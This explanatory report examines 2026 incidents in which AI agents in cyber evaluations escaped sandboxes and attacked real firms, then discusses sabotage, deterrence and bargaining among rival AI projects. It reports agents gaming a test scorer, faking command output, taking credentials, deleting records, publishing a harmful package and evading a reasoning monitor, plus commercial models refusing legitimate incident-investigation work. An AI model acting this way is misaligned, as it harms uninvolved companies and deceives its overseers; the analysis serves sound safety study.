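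Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it gave the company's cloud system a command that could have destroyed something, it asked only for a simulation of the result. The agents therefore did much less damage than their access might have allowed, though nobody has tested how much they could have done.

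### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack with a system that uses language models to separate real threats from the daily noise. Several of its security tools had produced warnings that might have revealed the attack sooner, but nobody gave them a high enough priority to connect them while it was under way. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on the Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

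Hugging Face then had to find out what the agents had done, and 17,000 events were too many to go through by hand. It first tried leading commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because their safety filters couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs stayed there. The model finished in hours what would normally have taken days. An ordinary search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken.

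If a front-runner attacks a competitor, the victim may need strong AI to investigate, and the strongest AI may belong to the attacker, which could refuse to help or give misleading answers. Public weights protect against this because nobody can take them back. GLM-5.2 didn't have to be the best model to be useful, because reading logs after an attack is easier than carrying one out.

OpenAI took much longer to notice than Hugging Face did. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, twelve days after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI did have an internal alert on July 19, but that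 was three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

For a week after cutting off the agents, Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it. OpenAI eventually admitted responsibility, which a hostile company presumably wouldn't do. Hugging Face might have found out anyway, since its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Schneier, a security technologist, thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis.

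### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

Hugging Face is an imperfect test of the argument about rival AI projects because it mainly hosts other people's models and is not a frontier developer. OpenAI is a frontier developer, and its agents also broke into its own systems. On July 19, agents escaped their sandbox, took control of a group of the company's cloud computers, and gained access to the service where OpenAI stores passwords and keys. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model, which had found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

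An outside attacker would have had a harder time, because these agents started on OpenAI's network and OpenAI had given them a login to a service there. OpenAI also says the activity didn't affect its customers' data or its products. Still, the agents had gained administrator access to part of a frontier developer's research systems by late June, and the company didn't recognize what it was dealing with until July 20.

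### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

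Within four hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, and any agent could then have submitted the right one. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't built, as far as Wijk and colleagues know.

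About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. All these numbers are estimates, because the investigators had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

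### Did the agents treat one another as rivals?

The message board gives some evidence about whether AIs treat other AIs as obstacles, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a misaligned AI to do. These agents cooperated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some deliberately ended their own runs, risking failure, to show the others how the scorer reacted. They agreed on signals for claiming work or stopping one another from interfering with it. One agent became a kind of manager and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

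This counts in favor of the argument's second step, which requires attacking many targets at once. Bostrom wondered whether an AI's copies would stay loyal to a common goal. In this case, separate copies organized themselves around one without anyone designing the arrangement.

The break-ins are much weaker evidence of how one company's AI would treat another's. Almost all the agents were copies of a single model, they were stuck on the same kind of problem, and none of them lost anything when another passed. Some that risked their own tasks believed they had already spoiled their chances. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to the message board. Two AIs that wanted different things and could each shut the other down would be in a different position. The closest case in July was GLM-5.2's analysis of the OpenAI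 agents, but GLM-5.2 was only doing the work that Hugging Face gave it.

Cooperation between AIs can be bad for people, as the alliance of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 in AI 2027 illustrates. Agents in the July case also tried to hide what they had done. They learned to fake the output of their own commands, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied contained a fake. All the fakes were small tests, and Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people rather than the scorer.

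### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it disclosed on July 30. The search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | How the incident ended |
|---|---|---|
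| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic found the January incident in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | No run stopped because the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used one victim's credentials to get into a security company's database | The public software library removed the package after about an hour |
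| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

In all four cases, Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional target and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The models didn't need new flaws to get in. In the first three cases that Anthropic disclosed, they used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) records that the company could at first reach two of the three affected organizations, and that neither had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

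Anthropic first thought that these incidents were mostly operational failures, because its models kept describing the internet as part of a simulation. In September it changed its mind, and it now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased toward the conclusion that let them continue, and that the models pursued their tasks recklessly.

The main evidence comes from experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers returned to points in the transcript, edited what the model could see and let it continue. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often admitted that it might do harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unmistakable. Researchers also showed other copies of the model the same computer output without the events leading up to it. Those copies were much more likely to recognize a real system, so Mythos 5 could interpret the clues when it had no task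 at stake.

When the researchers reran the internal model's transcript from earlier points, it kept attacking in most reruns. Its decision to stop in the original incident looked reassuring in July, but Anthropic may just have been lucky.

*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on August 5 Meta became the third company to disclose a break-in by its AI. In a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Meta blamed a set-up error by the testing firm Irregular. Willison also notes that Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. Outsiders learned of the Gemini hacks only months afterward.

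Irregular was also the testing partner in Anthropic's cases. The incidents at the three companies therefore happened partly because one firm's tests were open to the internet when they should have been closed, so they don't show that three companies' models independently learned to escape. Reuters also distinguishes between the cases, reporting that only OpenAI's agents found their own way out. In a fifth case involving Claude, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had used this access to take unauthorized actions.

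### What the tests measure

Cyber tests measure either what a model can do or what it will do if nobody stops it, and the second is harder to measure. OpenAI's own ExploitGym results imply that some model has solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once. This count is generous because one success in many attempts is enough. The tasks also end when an agent gets into a single program, which is only the first stage of an attack on a company.

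The UK AI Security Institute tests the later stages of an attack on practice networks that require a model to carry out a long series of steps. OpenAI cites the institute's results as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain complex operations over long periods. The July attack supports this. OpenAI says its agents found new routes into real systems without seeing the source code, although access to that code is supposed to be one of the defender's advantages.

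To measure its models' willingness to cause harm, Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic doesn't know how far to trust these figures, because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings weren't real.

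OpenAI built a similar test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers' models normally have. This preliminary result suggests that a few plain instructions about staying within bounds greatly reduce such attacks.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the earlier incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this behavior reliably. A second kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real. Mythos 5 wasn't trying to fool anyone, so an AI that was trying to might be harder to catch.

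### A warning or a badly designed test?

OpenAI attributes the July incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. On this view, the break-ins mostly show problems with testing. Companies told models to hack, gave them no clear limits, removed the usual filters and left a way out of the test environment. Better sandboxes and a sentence saying which targets were off-limits would have prevented much of what happened.

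The case for alarm is that the models developed this behavior without either company intending it, and both companies learned about it from attacks that had already happened. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had tried to probe and exploit its surroundings more often as training went on, partly because the training had rewarded some of these attempts. Many of the agents that joined the attack recognized that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly.

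Both accounts seem right about how the incidents came about, but for the singleton argument it matters more who the attacker is. The missing filters are a good reason to doubt that ordinary users' models will start attacking companies. But a company that had decided to attack a rival would switch the filters off too. The July case therefore shows roughly what that company's AI could do, and probably understates it, since OpenAI's agents were not trying to do damage and most of them were working on something else.

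The incidents are weaker evidence about an AI attacking on its own behalf. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond their assigned task, and the OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test. None showed any interest in other AI projects as competitors. But a model that will attack an uninvolved company to pass a test might also attack a competitor, without anyone suggesting it, if its task were to keep its developer ahead.

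### From breaking in to disabling

The only clear case of deliberate destruction in these incidents was Opus 4.7 deleting records, a small part of an attack on a company that doesn't appear to be an AI developer. The agents that overloaded OpenAI's internal service on July 4 stopped some work at a frontier developer, but by accident. OpenAI's hacking tests were running again on July 7. Hugging Face had rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials by July 16, three days after it cut the agents off.

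These recoveries took far less time than the delay of two months or more that a leader with a one-month lead would have to cause in the twelve-month example. They aren't a test of that example, though, because nobody was trying to prevent the recovery. An attacker that wanted to disable Hugging Face could have spent its 13 hours looking for backups.

It might also have used Hugging Face to reach others. Many developers download models and software from its site, and OpenAI was a customer. When Mythos 5 published its package on a public software library for about an hour, 15 systems installed it. Someone who quietly altered a popular file on Hugging Face could get into many AI projects without attacking any of them directly. Hugging Face checked the software it publishes and found it clean.

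OpenAI imposed the longest-lasting loss in the July case on itself. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, and had slowed other research to tighten its controls. An attacker who falsely claimed to have tampered with a rival's model, as Delaney imagines, would hope for a reaction like this. But OpenAI had other models to work on, and in November it was still among the leaders.

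## Would rivals retaliate, deter an attack or strike a deal?

OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and nobody retaliated. A government that caught a foreign AI disabling its country's AI projects would probably respond more harshly. The six-step argument assumes that neither the victims nor the states behind them can stop the attacker or destroy its lead. Some strategists expect states to sabotage a leading project before it can attack anyone.

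### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, calling the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name plays on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have ruined both.

If one state races to build a superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop the project. The state may be able to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI threatens everyone if the state loses control. Rivals could spy on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centers or power supply, and finally strike the data centers with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think no state that expected this response would dare to openly seek a monopoly.

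Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, that a state can't easily protect its project either. The data centers that train frontier models give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, where missiles can't reach them. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could cut off a rival's supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this could also make the state fall behind in the race.

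Offline copies and air gaps would hinder an AI attacking through networks, but they do not protect against missiles. States that want to stop a leader therefore have more ways to do so than the leader has to stop them in the cyber version of the singleton argument.

### Sabotage from behind

Sabotage by the leading project tends to make a singleton more likely, while sabotage by the projects behind it tends to prevent one. Suppose project A is one month ahead of project B. If A sets B back by two months, A's lead grows to three months. If B sets A back by two months, B ends up one month ahead.

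If B sabotages A while trailing it, B may just take the lead, with the same temptation that A had, and A would have reason to attack in turn. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI.

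Trailing projects have an easier task than the leader in some ways. The leader has to disable every close competitor, but the trailing projects only have to set back the leader, and any one of them could do it. If each of five had a 30 percent chance of success, and the results were independent, at least one would succeed 83 percent of the time. They also need to do less damage. In the twelve-month example, a leader with a one-month lead had to delay its follower by more than two months, but the follower could draw level by delaying the leader for just one. It therefore matters much less to trailing projects that hacking is a weak way to finish off a competitor.

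But the leader probably has the best AI for finding flaws in its own defenses, which would make it the hardest project to break into. If it expects sabotage, it also has a new motive to strike first. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND strategist Karl Mueller includes attacks that weaken an opponent's means of sabotage among the ways a state might protect its AI.

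A state with no hope of winning the AI race may be the most likely to sabotage its rivals. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason to attack than China, which can compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with no hope of winning might even prefer outright war if it also lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

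Much of the criticism is about the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and doubt that sabotage of AI has them.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | The doubt about AI sabotage |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable event | AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly calls for a response |
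| The victim can see the missiles coming | Developers might hide their data centers, and outsiders might misjudge what an AI can do |
| The victim knows who launched them | An AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| The victim can still strike back | Nobody knows what an AI attack would leave intact |
| Striking back is almost sure to do terrible damage | Developers can rebuild, or move their work elsewhere |
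| Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves | An advanced AI might escape its owners' control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Few governments think about AI in this way yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this misses the point, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. Under MAIM, a state stops a project before it becomes dangerous, rather than punishing an attack that has already happened, as it would under MAD. The state therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the other side doesn't need to know who stopped it.

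This seems a good answer to the rows about attribution and striking back. But it makes the first two rows more important, since a state that acts in advance has to decide when to act without an attack to respond to. The leader could also advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja do propose a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion, meaning AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. They add that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no country has tested that threshold.

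A country knows when its power grid fails, but AI research may become automated without any such clear event. Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. A foreign government would have to decide what percentage justified an attack, and learn the figure from a company that might prefer not to publish it.

Sabotage may also come too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. In Bostrom's twelve-month example, three months pass between the crossover and superintelligence. A government that needed one month to notice the crossover and another to decide what to do would have one month left to act,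 which might be enough if it had prepared the sabotage beforehand.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Even a credible threat of sabotage may fail to deter a state from pursuing its AI project. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* draws on earlier work with Mueller and another RAND colleague, which pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having an enemy destroy it. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of destroying a project, continuing gives the state a 20 percent chance of winning, while stopping gives it none.

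Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pressure would rise in steps. Each act of sabotage would be a warning of worse to come, and the racing state would have to spend more and more on protection, which would slow it down. If it still refused to negotiate, its rivals would know how determined it was and could justify harsher measures. This may be right, but then the threat works by extending beyond the AI project, to losses that the state would avoid by stopping.

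Attacking a rival's AI projects could also start a war. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He expects each side to watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could set off an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American nuclear policy document allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China would be taking a large risk even if it only hacked a data center.

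Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that talks, inspections and an agreed ladder of responses would reduce them. They are probably right about the source, but a government that has publicly promised to attack if a rival reaches a certain point may find it harder to back down in a crisis, even one that would have happened without MAIM.

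According to *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, deterrence also requires a racing state to be confident that another major power takes superintelligence seriously and will try to stop the project, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it judged, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is harder to define than a bomb, so governments would find it easier to convince themselves that nothing urgent was happening.

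### Delaney's three claims

Delaney later restated the MAIM argument on his own as three claims, giving each a rough probability. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage.

| Claim | Probability | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70 percent | Even a superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear weapons |
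| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60 percent | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up anyway |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60 percent | American leaders may see this as weakness |

Multiplying Delaney's three probabilities gives about 25 percent, the chance he puts on the whole pattern. Raising each probability by ten points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 percent. Because he counts the second claim as true only if American AI loses six months, the first two claims imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States then backs down. In a close race, a six-month delay would be more than enough for other projects to catch up.

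The remaining probability doesn't all favor a singleton. China might stay calm because it correctly expects that no one will gain a decisive advantage, in which case the singleton argument also fails. It might also expect this and be wrong. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and that spying on a project is easier than predicting its effect on the world.

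He treats whether MAIM will happen and whether anyone should want it as separate questions. The second depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make AI safe with more time, and how someone compares a future that the United States and China share with one that the United States dominates.

### How much security is too much?

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda by Barnett and Scher, MAIM requires AI companies' security to be strong enough to stop terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups from stealing advanced AI, but weak enough that states can see each other's progress and sabotage each other's projects.

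On the RAND scale, that seems to mean more than SL3, which is meant to keep out criminals and terrorists, and less than SL5, which is meant to keep out the strongest states. The SL4 protection Anthropic recommends would roughly fit, but the full protection the SL5 Task Force hopes for would not, at least where hackers are concerned. Delaney lists stopping short of SL5 among the policies that would suit someone who welcomes MAIM, because a government that can hack a project is less likely to bomb it.

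The range between too little security and too much could also narrow if the minimum adequate level rises. If a criminal group gets an AI that hacks as well as an intelligence agency does, defenses that keep out the group will keep out the agency too.

A more serious problem is that leaving every project open to attack, which is supposed to stop anyone from getting too far ahead, would also help a leading AI disable its competitors. The project with the best hackers gains the most from its rivals' weak security, and that project is probably the leader. Weak security prevents a singleton only if the states that are behind exploit it before the leader does.

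Barnett and Scher also say that states must be able to notice and respond to a dangerous project before it can secretly advance beyond the permitted level. They call the time needed for this advance the breakout time. So noticing the project, deciding how to respond and carrying out the sabotage must together take less time than that.

States could improve those odds by agreement. They could allow more monitoring of one another, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by letting countries fly reconnaissance missions over each other's territory. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as naval powers destroyed some of their own ships under a 1922 treaty. But if AIs could already automate AI research, the breakout time might be short even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete those AIs, and it would be hard to prove that they had.

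Barnett and Scher are unsure whether this arrangement would be stable. Repeated sabotage might stop working as the victims fixed their vulnerabilities, and the threat of sabotage wouldn't prevent countries from recklessly building a misaligned AI for economic reasons. They prefer an international halt to frontier AI work, with the means to enforce it.

Mazarr would instead make AI projects harder to disable. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither superpower could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the policy. In his alternative, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other closely, keep up with each other in AI, and hide, disperse and protect their data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also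 recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, whoever gets there first.

Mazarr's argument depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so nobody will gain a sudden, complete advantage. If he is right, resilient projects would survive a leader's attack, and there would be little reason to stop the leader in advance. But if one project could get far ahead of the others within months, resilience would also protect that project from everyone trying to stop it.

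### What would the attacker have to fear?

If the leader attacks anyway, its victims might respond in kind, which could cost the leader its position even if they did no more damage than they had suffered. Suppose A is one month ahead of both B and C, and sets B back by two months. If B does the same to A, A is again one month ahead of B but one month behind C. A state that is losing the race has less to fear from such an exchange because, as Mueller puts it, it might gladly trade its rook for an opponent's queen.

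States can also respond with other weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in another chapter of the same collection that advanced AI won't end nuclear deterrence. An attacker could never test, under real conditions, a plan to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons, and the opponent could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably, or cut them off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop someone from smuggling in a bomb. On this view, a country with a huge lead in AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power, or put much pressure on one over something it deeply cared about.

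*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is less reassuring about how long this will last. The United States formally began building the first of its new missile submarines in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use this class until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up science, an opponent may find ways to defeat such weapons much faster than the navy can change them. Fearon replies to such arguments that new weapons also take time to build and learn to use.

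A nuclear arsenal probably wouldn't deter every cyberattack on an AI company, however. Mueller thinks attacks on AI projects below some level of severity wouldn't provoke a nuclear response, and that neither side would know exactly where that level was. Threats also do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much, which is a problem for the leader because it needs to set several projects back by months.

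Some security specialists have pointed out that an attacker may need only one flaw to get in, but must then stay hidden through every stage of the operation, because the defender needs to spot only one of them. This is sometimes called the attacker's dilemma. The bigger the operation, the more chances there are for someone to notice it or for someone involved to talk.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Let *d* be the chance that the victims discover an attack and trace it to the attacker, *G* what the attacker gains if they don't, and *L* what it loses if they do. If discovery also wipes out the gain, the attack is worthwhile only if

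(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*

With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the gain has to be more than a quarter of the possible loss. If the attacker hits five developers and each has an independent 20 percent chance of tracing the attack, the chance of discovery, *d*, rises to 67 percent, and the gain has to be more than twice the possible loss.

Critics answer that a superintelligence would break these assumptions. Deterrence works only if the victims can still punish the attacker and can find something to punish. A superintelligence might invent a weapon that leaves nobody able to respond. It might first move some of its computers and factories underground or into space, where its opponents couldn't watch or reach them, and it wouldn't need human accomplices who might give it away. In the calculation, *L* would fall toward zero and discovery would no longer wipe out the gain, so even a small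 gain would justify the attack.

This is a strong answer for a finished superintelligence. But the leader in the twelve-month example has to attack by about month 7 or month 10, before its AI can do such things and while its data centers are still at known addresses in a country with courts and police. An AI that waited until no one could punish it would be safer from retaliation, but by then it would have little need to hack its competitors.

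### Coalitions against a leader

If the first superintelligence launches a cyberattack on its competitors and fails, Millidge expects other AIs to form coalitions against it. He thinks such an attack is the quickest way for it to gain a decisive advantage, and he urges AI companies to be paranoid about the threat.

He illustrates this with strategy games in which players build empires. A larger empire gets more land, people and science, which help it grow still larger. A player who gets ahead usually stays ahead against the computer, but often loses against other people, because they see what is happening and join forces. Over many rounds, he says, the players tend to settle into two alliances of about equal strength. A leading AI could be in the same position, able to beat any one competitor but not several at once.

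Whether rivals can contain the leader together depends on how much more capable it is. At METR's rate of improvement, a one-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest competitor, and two competitors of similar strength should have little trouble containing it. In Bostrom's growth model, a one-month lead eventually becomes a fortyfold advantage, and it is hard to imagine rivals finding enough allies to make up for that. An advantage that large requires an AI's capability to double in much less time than its lead. Millidge suspects it can't, partly because companies take three to six months to train a new model.

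Real coalitions also form more slowly than those in games. Millidge concedes that game players can talk to each other instantly and care only about winning, which wasn't true of historical states. A surprise cyberattack might be over before the other projects agreed there was a threat. Some might even welcome an attack that hurt a competitor more than it hurt them.

Millidge concludes that defenses that keep a misaligned AI from disabling its competitors would also keep a well-aligned AI from disabling misaligned ones. Millidge also concludes that someone who thinks a singleton would be bad has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because a close second place leaves the winner less time to take over. This second conclusion ignores the effect of racing on safety, but it explains why a developer in third place might think that staying in the race was good for the world.

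### When is a deal better than a fight?

Fighting wastes resources, so two opponents can usually find a deal that both prefer. Suppose a leader and a follower compete for resources worth 100, the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning a fight, and a fight would destroy 10. The leader can expect 63 from fighting (70 percent of 90) and the follower 27. Any division that gives the leader between 63 and 73 is better for both of them than fighting.

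Millidge similarly suggests that AIs in a stalemate could agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. He thinks AIs may be better at cooperating than people are.

A deal becomes harder if the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. If the leader thinks it has a 90 percent chance and the follower thinks its own chance is 40 percent, they expect to get 81 and 36 from a fight, which is more in total than there is to share. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI makes such mistakes likely. Spies can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers were already inside its systems. A leader that demonstrated its hacking skill to correct the follower's estimate would show the follower which flaws to repair.

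A bigger problem is that promises may not hold. Suppose the two agree today on 68 for the leader and 32 for the follower, and a month later the leader's chance of winning has risen to 95 percent. The leader could now expect 85.5 from a fight, so it would gain by breaking the agreement, and the follower can foresee this. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AIs would bargain. Delaney describes the same difficulty between countries, finding it hard to imagine any promise the United States could make before gaining a decisive advantage that would still bind it afterward.

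He does mention that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block anyone who tried to build a new AI without that rule. The promise would then be part of the system that gave the country its power. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to bind itself so tightly, and China would also need a way to check that the AI it had inspected was the one the Americans were using. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. The two AIs in AI 2027 solve the problem by gradually replacing themselves with a joint successor, which nobody yet knows how to build.

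Small exchanges are easier to enforce than one large bargain. Mueller advises making rewards continuous and conditional on good behavior, so that a state that breaks the agreement loses the remaining rewards. This works as long as the leader needs them. The threat of losing customers, chips and electricity from other countries can restrain a company that wants them, but not an AI that could supply all of these itself.

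A leader may also prefer a deal because winning would require sacrifices. Delaney distinguishes an advantage large enough to win from one large enough to win with almost no losses. With only the former, the United States might decide that fighting China would divert resources from its own rapid growth, end valuable trade and still put its cities at some risk. An AI company might reason the same way if its competitors still had a few ways to hurt it. Under the earlier rule for when to attack, holding back would then be worth almost as much as victory, so even a good chance of winning might not justify an attack.

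### What the United States and China have agreed

The governments most likely to need such a deal have started to talk. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

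The incident channel may matter most for deterrence. Hugging Face and OpenAI took a week to discover that they were investigating the same attack, even though they were companies in friendly contact. If an American company's escaped model attacked a Chinese AI project, Beijing might take it for an American act of war. A quick call could prevent that, provided the Americans knew what their model was doing and Beijing believed them.

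These accounts describe no commitment by either country to let the other inspect its AI projects, which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would need, or to leave the other's projects alone, which Mazarr's alternative would need. Mazarr adds that Chinese experts don't seem to expect China to lose suddenly, and see the competition as a gradual one in which using AI widely counts as much as having the best model. This makes preventive sabotage less likely for now. The risk would rise if they started to believe Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AI will bring, because a frightened rival may act on the exaggeration.

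### Would people be safe among several AIs?

Deterrence and bargaining might preserve several powerful AIs without benefiting people much. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes the most pessimistic argument, that people will stay better off than they were before AI only if the AIs are sufficiently aligned with them or people have enough leverage over the AIs. People have leverage because AIs need them for some things and because people could do harm if bargaining broke down, but both sources of leverage shrink as AIs become more capable. Whether people stay better off then depends on alignment, which will last only as long as someone reliably punishes AIs that drift away from it.

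In a multipolar world, the job of containing a rogue AI would probably fall to the other AIs. Millidge thinks they might be able to do it, much as a society contains its criminals, if attacking is no easier than defending and most AIs are aligned. People would also get more than one chance to make AI safe, since better AIs would soon follow a flawed first one, whereas with a singleton the first attempt has to work.

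But he also expects competition to weaken alignment. An AI that spends effort on people has less to spend on growth. If one AI doubles its resources every nine months, and a similar AI that devotes a tenth of its effort to people doubles them every ten months, the second will have half as much as the first after seven and a half years. It would then be less able to punish anyone, and might have to become less generous to survive.

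The AIs could avoid this if they agreed to limit their competition, but the agreement would also have to protect people's interests. People have the best chance of insisting on that early, while AIs still depend on them for chips, electricity and permission to operate. People would then face the follower's problem, since an AI that no longer needed them might not keep the agreement.
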